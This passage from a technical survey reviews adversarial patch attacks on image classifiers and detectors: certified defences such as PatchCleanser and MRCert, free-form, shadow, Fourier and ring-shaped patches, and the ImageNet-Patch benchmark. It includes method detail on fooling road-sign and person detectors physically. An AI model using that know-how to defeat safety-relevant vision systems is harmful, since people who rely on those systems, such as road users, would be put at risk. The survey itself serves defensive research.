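The training also helped against other shapes, but each shape needed its own certificate, based on a new set of interval calculations. A diamond made of rows of 1, 3, 5, 7, 5, 3 and 1 pixels has the same area as a 5-by-5 square but is seven pixels wide, so a proof for the square does not cover it.

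Chiang and colleagues describe the loss as no more than 5% in most cases on MNIST and no more than 6% on CIFAR-10, which is generous. On MNIST, five of the 11 results for other shapes are more than five percentage points below the result for the square, and the result for the 25-pixel line is 27.3 points below it. On CIFAR-10, the result for the 16-pixel rectangle is 7.9 points below.

The results for rectangles do not isolate the effect of shape, because some rectangles had slightly more pixels than the square and the table shows only the worst result among them. The researchers suggest that the defence did badly against lines because lines overlap less with the squares used in training. That cannot be the full explanation, since the 25-pixel line lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points on CIFAR-10. Handwritten digits consist of strokes, so a white line may be better than a square at turning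 one digit into another.

### Two rounds of black squares

*PatchCleanser* describes a defence that works with any classifier and does not need to calculate anything inside it. It hides parts of the image behind black squares, large enough and close enough together that one of them will hide the whole patch, wherever it is. (The paper calls these squares masks, but the defender controls them, unlike the attacker's mask M.)

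If the patch is p pixels wide and the black squares start s pixels apart, each square must be at least

m = p + s − 1

pixels wide. For a 32-by-32 patch in a 224-by-224 image, with six black squares in each row, s is 33 and m is 64. The squares start at columns 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. A patch that starts at column 32 ends at column 63, just inside the first square, and a patch that starts one column later fits inside the next. The same spacing from top to bottom gives 36 squares in all.

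Suppose that a photograph of a dog carries a patch that usually makes the classifier answer "cat". The defence works as follows:

1. Make 36 copies of the photograph, each with one black square, and classify them. If all the answers agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree, find the most common label. Take each copy that received a different label, add each of the 36 squares to it in turn, and classify the results.
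3. If all the new answers match the label that the copy received in step 1, return that label. Otherwise, reject the copy.
4. If every such copy fails, return the most common label from step 1.

An image gets a certificate if the classifier labels the clean version correctly with every pair of black squares, including pairs in which both squares are in the same place. With 36 possible positions for each square, that means 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 tests.

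The proof is short. Suppose that the clean photograph passes all 666 tests and an attacker then adds a patch. One of the black squares hides the patch completely. With that square in place, the attacked photograph is identical to the clean one with the same square, so the classifier answers "dog". The defence therefore cannot return a wrong label:

- In step 1, the answers cannot all be "cat", because at least one copy gives "dog".
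- In step 3, a wrong label cannot survive, because one of the added squares hides the patch and the answer becomes "dog".
- In step 4, the most common label cannot be wrong. If "cat" were the most common label, the copy with the hidden patch would have kept its label "dog" throughout step 3, and the defence would already have returned it.

The patch's colours play no part in this argument. It only requires one black square to hide the whole patch.

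With a vision transformer, PatchCleanser had a certified accuracy of 62.1% on ImageNet against one square covering 2% of the image. The best earlier defence in the comparison had 26.0%. PatchCleanser's clean accuracy was 83.9%, less than a percentage point below the undefended model's.

### Equal areas, different outlines

The defender has to choose the patch size in advance. Suppose the defender prepares for a square patch of 22 by 22 pixels, which covers 484 pixels, or just under 1% of a 224-by-224 image. With six black squares in each row, the formula makes each black square 55 pixels wide, with 34 pixels from the start of one to the start of the next.

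A circle with the same area is 24.8 pixels across, so a square must be about 25 by 25 to contain it. If the circle lies between columns 31 and 55, the first black square ends one column too early and the second starts three columns too late. Neither hides the whole circle, so the proof fails. The visible sliver might be too small to fool the classifier, but the certificate no longer guarantees that.

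The table shows how much larger the enclosing square must be for other shapes of the same area.

| Shape with an area of 484 pixels | Upright square that contains it | Area of that square |
|---|---|---|
| Upright square | 22 × 22 | 484 pixels |
| Circle | 25 × 25 | 625 pixels |
| Square turned by 45 degrees | 32 × 32 | 1,024 pixels |
| Upright equilateral triangle | 34 × 34 | 1,156 pixels |
| Strip of 4 by 121 pixels | 121 × 121 | 14,641 pixels |

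A certificate for the upright 22-by-22 square covers none of the other four shapes. The rotated square matters in practice because it could be the same printed sticker at a different angle.

A defender can guard against a compact shape by preparing for a square large enough to enclose it. *PatchCleanser* gives certified accuracies on ImageNet of 66.4%, 62.1% and 59.0% for squares covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the image. The triangle's enclosing square covers 2.3%, so including the triangle would lower certified accuracy by roughly four to seven percentage points compared with the 1% square. This approach is impractical for the strip, which needs a square larger than 112 by 112 pixels, a size at which certified accuracy is already only 20.5%.

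Many patches in attack experiments are also larger than those in the standard certification tests. A round toaster sticker covering 10% of a 224-by-224 image would be about 80 pixels wide. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is 46.1% for squares of 64 by 64 pixels, so the figure for the sticker would be between 20.5% and 46.1%.

### Any small rectangle, or two squares

Covering long, thin patches requires long, thin black rectangles. In one PatchCleanser experiment, the attacker could use any rectangle covering at most 1% of the image, or 501 pixels. This allows thousands of shapes, from 1 by 224 pixels to 22 by 22.

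Every allowed rectangle fits inside at least one of six rectangles, which measure 5 × 224, 12 × 83, 23 × 38, 39 × 20, 84 × 12 and 224 × 5 pixels (height × width). A patch 10 pixels high, for example, can be at most 50 pixels wide, so it fits inside the 12 × 83 rectangle. The defence therefore prepares black rectangles for these six sizes, instead of a separate set for every allowed rectangle, and runs the same two rounds.

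The defence can also handle two patches by treating each pair of black squares as one. The certificate then requires the classifier to be right with every combination of four squares. The table gives certified accuracy on 500 random images from each collection. ImageNette is a subset of ImageNet with ten classes that are easy to tell apart.

| Patches the attacker may use | ImageNette | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
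|---|---|---|---|
| One square covering 1% | 96.6% | 68.2% | 92.6% |
| Any one rectangle covering up to 1% | 91.8% | 49.8% | 82.6% |
| One square covering 2% | 95.6% | 63.2% | 91.2% |
| Two squares covering 1% each | 89.2% | 45.8% | 76.6% |

Allowing any rectangle lowered guaranteed accuracy by 4.8 percentage points on ImageNette but by 18.4 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Splitting a square covering 2% of the image into two 1% squares lowered it by 6.4 points on ImageNette and 17.4 on ImageNet. A guarantee for a single region does not cover a patch split into scattered pieces, unless one region of the permitted size contains them all.

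Even the guarantee for all small rectangles does not cover the 484-pixel circle. A rectangle must measure at least 25 pixels in both directions to contain the circle, and each of the six is narrower than that in one direction. The defender could add a 25-by-25 square to the list, but each addition creates more black shapes to test and more ways to hide the object. The paper acknowledges that underestimating the size or shape of a patch undermines the defence.

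### The cost of running the defence

PatchCleanser is slow because it runs the entire classifier for every black square. Xiang and colleagues designed PatchCURE to be faster. It runs the early layers only once. Each feature these layers produce depends on only a small part of the image, so a small patch can corrupt only some of the features. PatchCURE then blanks out groups of features instead of pixels and repeats only the remaining layers.

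The speeds of several defences were measured on the same graphics card. The certified accuracies are for ImageNet, with one square patch covering 2% of the image.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (vision transformer) | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 |
| PatchCURE, a fast version | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182.0 |
| PatchCleanser, fast setting | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
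| PatchCleanser, most robust setting | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| PatchCURE, most robust version | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |

PatchCURE made a fast defence much stronger, but reaching the highest certified accuracy still took about 96 times as much computing time as running an undefended model.

### Training classifiers to see past black squares

A classifier can be certified on more images if it learns to recognise partly hidden objects. PatchCleanser used training photographs with black squares in random places. In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) instead looked for squares that made each training photograph especially hard to classify. Testing all 666 pairs of squares every time would have been too slow, so they chose one bad position and then another, searching with large squares first and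 then smaller ones. This took 26 runs of the classifier. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, the new training raised certified accuracy from 61.2% to 63.1% against a 2% square and from 58.1% to 62.3% against a 3% square. Clean accuracy fell by about one point.

Training matters even more for traffic signs, which often differ only in a small symbol at the centre. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested PatchCleanser on 2,000 German signs, assuming one square patch covering 2.4% of the image. With ordinary training, a ResNet-50 had a certified accuracy of only 4.8%, and a smaller network had 1.7%. A black square over the centre raised the smaller network's error rate to between 50% and 59%. None of the 651 speed-limit signs received a certificate, because a 30 sign and an 80 sign look the same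 without their digits.

The researchers then trained both networks on signs with pairs of the defence's own black squares, often placing one near the centre. Certified accuracy rose to 60.0% for the ResNet-50 and 53.5% for the smaller network. When they attacked the signs with patches, the defended ResNet-50 labelled 85.7% correctly. They had computed those patches against the undefended network, so an adaptive attack might lower accuracy further. However, no attack with a single square of that size could reduce the ResNet-50's accuracy on these images below 60.0%.

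### A higher figure with a gap in the proof

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet against a 2% square. This is well above Saha and colleagues' 63.1%, but CertMask's proof is incomplete.

CertMask uses only one round of black squares, arranged so that a fixed number of them, k (six in the main tests), hide any patch completely. If all the labels agree, the defence returns that label. If they disagree and one label appears exactly k times, it returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the most common label.

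The paper's theorems prove that enough squares hide the patch, but not that this voting rule returns the correct label. With the settings for a 2% patch, the paper's formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 black squares. Suppose the six copies whose squares hide the patch produce "dog", one other copy also produces "dog", and the remaining 1,169 produce "cat". "Dog" appears seven times, not six, so the defence returns "cat". An attacker could exploit this with a patch that fails on one extra copy, which is easier than making a patch that works on all of them.

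One round of black squares is enough to detect a disagreement but does not always identify the correct label. Minority Reports, which uses one round only to raise an alarm, had a certified accuracy of 74.3% in the *PatchCleanser* experiments. CertMask's 75.5% is close, and may be better evidence that the classifier tolerates one black square than that the defence always recovers the label.

The computing advantage is also uncertain. Lyu and colleagues point out that their method's computation grows linearly with the number of black squares, while PatchCleanser's can grow quadratically. But their method needs 1,176 classifier runs for 1,176 squares, while PatchCleanser with 36 squares has at most 666 different pairs to run.

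Their certificates assume one patch of known width and height, but the patch need not be rectangular if it fits within those limits. Chiang and colleagues made the same allowance for squares in 2020.

### Certificates for images that already have a patch

PatchCleanser's certificate depends on tests of the clean photograph, but a camera in use may capture only the patched one. A defender could run the same tests on the image that arrives, checking whether the classifier's answer stays the same under every pair of black squares. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove that a successfully attacked image cannot pass these tests if its clean version qualified for a certificate, because the black square that hides the patch brings back the original label and the answers then disagree.

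MRCert places combinations of up to four black squares on an image. Given a patched image, it searches for one square after which adding up to three more never changes the label. If it finds one, no further patch of the permitted size could change the defence's label. The clean photograph differs from the patched one only inside an area of that size, so the defence must give both the same label.

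Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 random ImageNet photographs with square patches. Among the images that fooled the undefended classifier, MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1% when the patches were 16 by 16 pixels and 24.8% when they were 32 by 32. PatchCURE could not certify any of them.

The stricter tests reduced certified accuracy on clean images. Against a 32-by-32 square, it was 39.5% for MRCert and 53.4% for PatchCURE in the same experiments, and against a 16-by-16 square, it was 57.8% and 63.5%. MRCert took 34 hours on one graphics card to certify all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

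## When the outline itself is optimised, 2022 to 2026

Most of the attacks described so far fix the patch's outline and optimise only what goes inside it. In *Shape Matters* (2022), Chen and colleagues examine how much the outline matters, using an attack called Deformable Adversarial Patch that adjusts the outline and texture together. Other researchers have optimised the outlines of shadows and of plain white patches, and one group fitted patches to the edges of road signs.

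### A centre, 36 rays and a soft border

A program can optimise a patch's colours because a small change in colour makes a small change in the loss. The patch's shape is harder to optimise because the mask that defines it contains only 0s and 1s. Moving the border slightly either changes no entries in the mask or flips some between 0 and 1, so there is no usable gradient.

Chen and colleagues describe the outline by a centre point, O, and 36 rays at equal angles. The end of each ray is a corner of a polygon, and each pair of neighbouring rays forms a triangle. To find out whether a pixel C lies inside the patch, the program extends the line from O through C until it meets the triangle's outer side at a point D. It then computes

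q = |OC| / |OD|

M(C) = ½ · [1 + tanh(−100 · (q − 1))]

The ratio q is below 1 inside the patch and above 1 outside. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so M is close to 1 inside, close to 0 outside, and changes quickly but smoothly at the border. Suppose the border is 20 pixels from the centre in some direction. The mask value is almost exactly 1 at 18 pixels, 0.88 at 19.8 pixels, 0.5 at the border and 0.12 at 20.2 pixels. If the rays get slightly longer, the pixels near the border become slightly more opaque, and the program can calculate how that affects the loss.

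The attack starts from a circle and runs for 100 steps. In each of the first 70, the program changes every colour value and every ray length in the direction that helps the attack. It then rounds the mask to ones and zeros and uses the last 30 steps to adjust only the colours. Larger patches work better, so the rays would keep growing if nothing limited them. Once the patch exceeds a chosen share of the image, the program adds a penalty proportional to the mask's average to push the area back down.

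In their appendix, Chen, Li and colleagues report that the steepness of 100 gave a success rate of 93.1% on ResNet-152 with patches covering about 2% of the image. A steepness of 10 gave only 77.1%, probably because the border was too blurred during the search to predict the effect of a sharp one. Using 120 rays instead of 36 improved the results only slightly and more than doubled the computing time.

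Each ray crosses the border only once, which rules out hooks and holes. Chen and colleagues also tried a version with three lengths per ray, which allows both. With patches of about 1% of the image, this version raised the attack's success rate on ResNet-152 from 78.8% to 82.3% but lowered it slightly on a vision transformer, from 80.9% to 80.2%.

### Plain white patches

To measure the effect of the outline alone, the researchers made the patches white and optimised only the ray lengths. They fixed each patch at a random position. They also tested each free-form patch's convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched round the patch. The hull covers the whole patch and fills in its notches.

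The table gives the share of photographs that each white patch made the classifier mislabel. Every shape except the hull was limited to about 3% of the image.

| Classifier | Circle | Square | Free-form | Hull of the free-form patch | Free-form area | Hull area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 3.3% | 1.3% | 23.6% | 5.0% | 2.4% | 5.7% |
| MobileNet v2 | 6.8% | 4.4% | 25.8% | 9.1% | 2.5% | 5.7% |
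| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | 2.2% | 1.6% | 20.7% | 4.4% | 2.5% | 5.1% |

On ResNet-152, the hull covered more than twice as much of the photograph as the free-form patch but caused about a fifth as many errors. The free-form patch therefore cannot work mainly by covering the object. Its notches and spikes must matter, perhaps because they create sharp edges that the classifier treats as evidence for another label.

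The circles and squares differed slightly in area, and the paper's tables are inconsistent about which was larger. A square of 39 by 39 pixels covers 3.031% of a 224-by-224 image, but the table of white patches lists that figure for the circle and 3.023% for the square. The tables of textured patches list the reverse. If the shapes' names are swapped in the white-patch table, and not just their areas, the circle's 3.3% belongs to the square and the square's 1.3% to the circle. The comparison with the free-form patch would still hold, because both figures are far below its 23.6%.

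Even with an optimised outline and a limit of 5% of the image, a white patch fooled ResNet-152 on only 27.2% of photographs. The plain grey rectangles in the PatchAttack experiments fooled ResNet-50 every time, but the attacker could choose where to put them. The networks and areas differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that position may matter more than outline for a plain patch.

### How much the outline adds to a texture

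Chen and colleagues then optimised the texture too. They compared their patches with square and circular ones made with Brown and colleagues' method, computing a separate patch for each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the classifiers had labelled correctly. Any wrong label counted as a success. These are the results for ResNet-152.

| Area limit | White circle | White free-form | Textured square | Textured circle | Textured free-form | Area of textured free-form |
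|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.9% | 5.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 52.2% | 0.41% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 10.3% | 71.0% | 74.4% | 78.8% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 2.6% | 18.4% | 89.5% | 91.2% | 93.1% | 1.70% |
| 3% | 3.3% | 23.6% | 96.5% | 97.8% | 97.9% | 2.62% |
| 5% | 4.6% | 27.2% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 4.55% |

At a patch size of 2%, giving a white circle a free-form outline raises success by about 16 percentage points, while giving it an optimised texture raises success by almost 89. Once the patch has that texture, changing the outline from a circle to a free-form shape adds only 1.9 points. The outline helps most when the patch is very small. At 0.5% it adds 7.4 points, but at 3% and above it can add little because almost every textured patch succeeds.

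The free-form patches were also about 15% smaller than the fixed ones at the 2% limit, so the table slightly understates their advantage. However, Chen and colleagues averaged the areas only over photographs on which the attack succeeded.

The choice between a circle and a square made little difference. At the 1% limit, the circle led by 3.4 points, but it was also about 9% larger than the square, so the lead is hard to interpret. At 2% and 3%, the circle was slightly smaller than the square and still did better, by less than two points. On traffic signs, a square covering about 1% fooled the classifier EfficientNet-b7 on 45.0% of images and a circle on 39.4%, so neither shape is always stronger.

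For targeted attacks, Chen and colleagues chose the label with the lowest score, which is the hardest target. At the 3% limit, the free-form patch produced that label on 48.7% of photographs and the circle on 44.3%. How the texture was computed mattered much more than the shape. A circle made with the loss that Karmon and colleagues used for LaVAN succeeded on only 23.9%.

An attacker who can choose the colours therefore gains little from also choosing the outline, at least when the patch covers 2% or more of the image. The outline matters more when the attacker has only plain material or very little space.

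### Classifiers that rely on shape, and classifiers trained on noise

Chen and colleagues expected free-form patches to be especially effective against Shape-Network. They tested its later versions and also the version trained only on repainted photographs, which Yang and colleagues probably had not tested. They also attacked "debiased" networks, which are designed to use both shape and texture, and networks trained on faint adversarial noise. The table shows error rates with patches covering about 0.5% of the image.

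| Network | Errors before the attack | Square | Circle | Free-form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-152 | 0% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 52.2% |
| ResNet-50, repainted photographs only | 20.3% | 70.4% | 70.1% | 74.1% |
| ResNet-50, both kinds, then normal photographs | 2.1% | 41.6% | 44.3% | 44.3% |
| ResNet-50, debiased | 2.3% | 42.5% | 44.0% | 46.6% |
| ResNet-152, debiased | 2.1% | 33.3% | 34.1% | 37.4% |
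| ResNet-152, trained on noise | 36.8% | 61.0% | 60.6% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-152, trained on noise, with feature denoising | 30.1% | 59.3% | 59.0% | 62.3% |

Compared with no attack, the free-form patch raised the error rate by 53.8 points on the network trained only on repainted photographs and by 44.3 points on the debiased ResNet-50. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that a classifier relying on shape is more vulnerable to their attack. But a patch with a plain circular outline produced nearly the same gap, with rises of 49.8 and 41.7 points. The network that relied most on shape was more vulnerable to textured patches in general, and the free-form outline added only four points to its error rate. Relying on shape evidently does not protect a classifier from patches, nor does it seem to make the outline much more important.

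Debiased training gave ResNet-152 some protection, reducing the free-form patch's success rate from 52.2% to 37.4%. At the 5% limit, this advantage almost disappeared, and error rates were 98.5% for the debiased network and 99.8% for the standard one. The networks trained on noise lost fewer correct answers to the small patches than the standard ResNet-152 did, but they mislabelled about a third of the photographs even without a patch.

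### Free-form patches against four defences

The researchers next tested four defences against patches covering about 2% of the image. They used adaptive attacks on Local Gradient Smoothing and Digital Watermarking, computing the gradient through the filter for the first and using Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation for the second. The other two, PatchGuard and Derandomized Smoothing, are certified defences. Derandomized Smoothing classifies many partial views of the image and takes a vote, so a small patch can affect only some of the votes.

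| Defence and classifier | Errors before the attack | Square | Circle | Free-form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, ResNet-152 | 0% | 89.5% | 91.2% | 93.1% |
| Local Gradient Smoothing, ResNet-152 | 3.7% | 51.0% | 51.4% | 53.9% |
| Digital Watermarking, ResNet-152 | 10.2% | 69.4% | 68.5% | 69.5% |
| PatchGuard, BagNet-17 | 24.8% | 31.2% | 31.3% | 32.7% |
| Derandomized Smoothing, ResNet-50 | 7.8% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.4% |

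The free-form patch had the highest success rate against every defence, but it beat the better of the two fixed shapes by only 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points. A difference of 0.1 points amounts to one photograph. None of these defences depended much on the patch being round or square.

Chen and colleagues' attacks on the two filters could probably have been stronger. They left accuracy under Local Gradient Smoothing at about 46%, whereas the earlier adaptive attack by Chiang and colleagues had reduced it to 14% with patches covering a similar share of the image. The classifiers differed, and Chen and colleagues allowed only 100 steps. A longer search might widen the differences between outlines or remove them.

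A free-form patch can fall outside a certificate's coverage even when its area is small. With patch area limited to 2% of the image, the white patches on ResNet-152 covered 1.6% on average, but their hulls covered 4.1%. A hull of that size only fits in a square at least 46 pixels wide, so the usual certificate against 32-by-32 squares does not cover it.

### Fifty photographs of printed patches

Chen and colleagues also printed free-form patches covering about 5% of the image and put them next to everyday objects such as envelopes, pens and rulers. They took 50 photographs, covering ten classes with five placements of each. Without a patch, the classifier mislabelled 16% of these scenes.

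| Patch, seen straight on in medium light | Errors |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| White free-form | 30% |
| Brown and colleagues' method | 34% |
| PS-GAN | 44% |
| Textured free-form | 60% |

The free-form patch's lead was much larger when the patches were printed than on screen, where all the textured patches of this size fooled ResNet-152 almost every time. An outline may survive printing better than fine differences in colour. The sample is too small to say much more, since the gap between PS-GAN and the free-form patch is eight photographs. When the camera moved 30 degrees to either side, the free-form patch's success rate fell to 40% and 44%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the angle distorting the outline, but they report no figures for the other patches at these angles.

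### Triangular shadows on road signs

*Shadows can be Dangerous* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on road-sign classifiers that uses a shadow, which has an outline but no texture of its own. The attacker uses a piece of cardboard to cast a triangular shadow on the sign. The shadow darkens the pixels it covers, so it resembles a partly transparent patch more than a sticker.

To simulate a shadow, the program converts the image to a colour system that separates lightness, L, from hue. Inside the triangle it replaces L with k · L and leaves the other two values alone. In a sample of real shadows, k averaged 0.43, which would reduce a lightness of 80 to about 34.

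The attacker sees only the classifier's scores, so the program has to find the triangle's three corners by trial and error. Estimating gradients worked badly because each pixel is either in the shadow or out of it, the same obstacle Chen and colleagues avoided by softening the border. Zhong and colleagues used particle swarm optimisation instead. The program keeps a population of candidate triangles and moves each one partly towards its own best position so far and partly towards the best position so far in the whole population. It stops when the classifier gives a wrong label.

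With k at 0.43, the attack fooled a classifier of American signs on 98.2% of test images, after an average of 91 queries, and a classifier of German signs on 90.5%, after an average of 127. The researchers had left out images that were already dark. At k = 0.7, which makes the shadow faint, the rates fell to 72.7% and 66.7%.

More complicated outlines worked slightly better.

| Edges of the shadow | American signs | German signs |
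|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.0% | 90.8% |
| 5 | 98.9% | 93.7% |
| 7 | 99.5% | 96.8% |
| 9 | 99.6% | 97.6% |

Zhong and colleagues kept to triangles because a shadow with nine edges looks unnatural and is harder to cast. Shadows are another case where the outline matters somewhat when the attacker cannot control the texture. However, the method does not limit the shadow's size, so polygons with more edges may also have covered more of the sign.

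Outdoors, the team filmed an American "Speed Limit 25" sign while moving a camera towards it. The classifier mislabelled all 220 frames and gave "Speed Limit 35" for 95.9% of them. In a dark stairwell lit by a torch, it mislabelled between 95% and 100% of the frames for four signs. The researchers marked the sign by hand in each outdoor frame, so the outdoor test did not include detecting the sign.

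They also calculated the effect of a fixed piece of cardboard as the sun moves. In a simulation set for 8:30 in the morning, the classifier labelled a German 30 sign as an 80 sign for about two minutes and as a 20 sign for another 46 seconds, but labelled it correctly before and after. The attack needs a single strong light and cannot reliably force a chosen label. *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (2024), which extended the method to Street View images, adds that the attacker must define a separate mask for every image.

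Local Gradient Smoothing would probably not smooth out such a shadow, because the darkened area is no rougher than the sign underneath. Training helps more. Zhong and colleagues retrained both classifiers with random shadows, which reduced the attack's success to 59% on American signs and 74% on German ones and barely affected clean accuracy.

More recent classifiers are also vulnerable, even to shadows computed for another model. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) made shadows for an older classifier of German signs and tested them on four newer networks. Accuracy fell from 96–99% to 57–71%. Nine common defences, including JPEG compression and median filtering, lowered accuracy on the shadowed signs further in 31 of the 36 combinations of defence and network.

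The team's own method, LAMDA, trains the network to match its internal features to written descriptions of the signs. It raised accuracy under shadows by 3.3 to 12.5 points without using any shadowed images in training. The researchers did not compute new shadows against the defended networks, so an adaptive attack might remove some of the gain.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RFLA*, used a mirror in place of the cardboard. A coloured plastic sheet and a paper cut-out in front of the mirror cast a tinted shape onto the object. Their program places the shape's corners on a circle, so adding corners changes a line into a triangle, rectangle, pentagon or hexagon. It also searches for the colour and transparency. In simulations, lines alone fooled six ImageNet classifiers on 72% to 89% of images, and the paper reports over 99% for the full method. Because colour, position and outline vary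 together, the higher figure does not show how much the outline contributes.

### Outlines made from waves

Rays cannot draw every outline. Wang, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks*, describe the border with a Fourier series, a sum of simple rotations:

F(t) = Σ c_k · e^(ikt), with k running from −K to K

As t goes from 0 to 2π, F(t) travels once round the border. The number c₀ sets the centre, c₁ and c₋₁ set a basic ellipse, and the others add finer detail, so a larger K allows a more detailed border. If c₁ is 30 and the rest are zero, the border is a circle of radius 30 pixels. Setting c₋₂ to 5 as well turns the circle into a rounded triangle, because the distance from the centre then varies between 25 and 35 pixels three times in each circuit.

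The program turns the border into a mask by calculating a winding number for each pixel. It follows a point once round the border, adds up the changes in the point's direction as seen from the pixel, and divides the total by a full circle. The result is about 1 for pixels inside the border, where the changes add up to a full circle, and 0 for pixels outside, where they cancel out. Every part of the sum changes smoothly with the coefficients, so the program can compute how each coefficient affects the loss. Penalties on the higher frequencies discourage thin spikes.

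The researchers first made silhouettes on a black background and optimised them until a classifier gave a chosen label. With K above 20, they succeeded for more than 96% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes on most of seven classifiers, and for about 90% on a Swin transformer. Some silhouettes looked right to people, such as a fish for "tench", while the one for "golden retriever" was more abstract. An outline can therefore carry enough information to determine a label. However, these silhouettes were alone in the image, whereas a white patch on a photograph has to compete with the object shown there.

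Wang and colleagues came closer to a patch attack when they blacked out part of a photograph and optimised the outline of the hidden area. Hiding 26.2% of a photograph of a great white shark, including the teeth and fin, changed the label to "hammerhead". Hiding 11.5% of one of a boxer dog changed the dog's label to "basenji". Both hidden areas are large compared with the textured patches above, and two examples are too few to establish a success rate.

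They tested white Fourier patches only on object detectors. In one example, a detector's confidence that a person was present stayed at 93% or higher with rectangles, ellipses, triangles and stars, but fell to 15.9% with an optimised outline of similar area. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, an earlier study of detectors, reported success rates of 73.3% for its optimised outline, 15% for a circle and under 6% for squares, rectangles and triangles. The patches' position and size suited the optimised outline, which may explain some of the gap. Simple outlines can still influence a detector's output. *APRICOT* (2019) reported that detectors often labelled square patches as kites and round ones as doughnuts.

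Outline matters most to an attacker facing a thermal camera, which does not detect printed colours. In *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*, Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026) cut Fourier shapes from foil insulation and attached them to people. They counted an attack as successful when the detector's confidence in the person fell below 50%. The success rate was 100% at 35 to 45 metres, 88% at 25 to 35 metres and 31% at 15 to 25 metres. With a stricter threshold of 10%, the success rate never exceeded 11%.

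Yong and colleagues also adapted the ray method of Chen and colleagues to this task. They found that its effect depended heavily on fine, jagged edges, so a small cutting error could spoil it. They say rays can draw only shapes whose border each ray crosses once. That is true of the basic method, but not of the version with several lengths per ray. These results all come from detectors, so they don't show how well a Fourier patch would work on a classifier.

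### Patches along the edge of a sign

In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose the outline themselves, rather than having the program optimise it, so that the symbol on a road sign would stay visible. They use a segmentation model, which separates an object from its background, to find the sign's edge, then make a ring-shaped mask that follows it. The ring is 4% as wide as the image's shorter side and covers less than 10% of the image on average. A generator network fills the ring with a texture that lowers the classifier's score for the correct label and stays close to the surrounding colours and patterns.

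The researchers tested the attack on 265 images of 53 kinds of sign. The best success rates during 100 rounds of training were 80.1% on ResNet-50, 84.1% on a smaller sign classifier, 89.2% on ResNet-18 and 92.0% on MobileNet. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best round. On ResNet-18, the ring did about as well as the shadow attack and better than Brown's method, but Brown's square covered only 3.5% of the image, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether a ring is a better shape than a square.

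Wider rings worked better but covered more of the sign. Nobody judged how noticeable the rings were. The colour penalty starts only when the average colour difference from the surroundings exceeds 12 on a standard scale, though differences above 10 are clearly noticeable according to the guide that Ji and colleagues cite.

To test the attack physically, the team printed the altered images on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away. The attack succeeded on 78.3% of photographs against the classifier it was designed for and on 43.3% to 51.7% against three others. Success fell with distance. The team did not attach a ring to a real sign or photograph one from the distance of an approaching car.

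A ring is difficult for defences that cover parts of the image with black squares, because a square large enough to hide the whole ring would also hide the sign. But the ring's position is predictable, so a defender could black out the edge of every sign and classify the symbol in the middle. Ji and colleagues did not test this defence, and the classifier would lose whatever it learns from the sign's outline.

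## Standard test patches and the problem of unseen patches, 2022 to 2026

Most of the researchers described so far computed new patches for each study, and often for each photograph. This takes a lot of computing time and makes results hard to compare between groups. In 2022, a fixed, public set of patches for testing any ImageNet classifier became available. Other researchers soon used it to train patch detectors, and found that a detector can recognise one patch almost perfectly and still miss many others.

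### Ten squares and 127 classifiers

ImageNet-Patch, made by Pintor and colleagues, is a set of ten square patches, each 50 by 50 pixels, or about 5% of a 224-by-224 image. Their target labels are soap dispenser, cornet, plate, banana, cup, typewriter keyboard, electric guitar, hair spray, sock and cellular phone. Following Brown and colleagues, the group optimised each patch on several networks at once, in this case AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet. Each update to a patch's colours combined the gradients from all three networks, which favours patterns that mislead all of them.

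The group then pasted each patch onto the same 5,000 ImageNet photographs at random angles and positions, producing 50,000 test images. RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers, uses these 5,000 photographs to test resistance to faint noise, so researchers can compare a model's results under both kinds of attack. To test a new classifier, they only need to run it on the finished images.

Pintor and colleagues tested 127 classifiers and gave detailed figures for 15 of them, in five groups of three. The table shows the average for each group.

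| Group | Correct without patch | Correct with patch | Target label ranked first | Target label in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used to make the patches | 61.3% | 16.5% | 43.2% | 79.3% |
| Ordinary training | 71.0% | 47.4% | 7.1% | 35.0% |
| Trained on faint adversarial noise | 60.0% | 45.5% | 0.4% | 4.1% |
| Trained to resist common image corruptions | 67.3% | 43.9% | 5.0% | 24.8% |
| Trained on much more data | 79.5% | 66.9% | 4.7% | 31.5% |

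On networks with ordinary training, the patches caused many errors but rarely made the network choose the target label. Still, that label was among the ten highest-scoring for 35% of images, compared with about 1% for a label picked at random from the 1,000.

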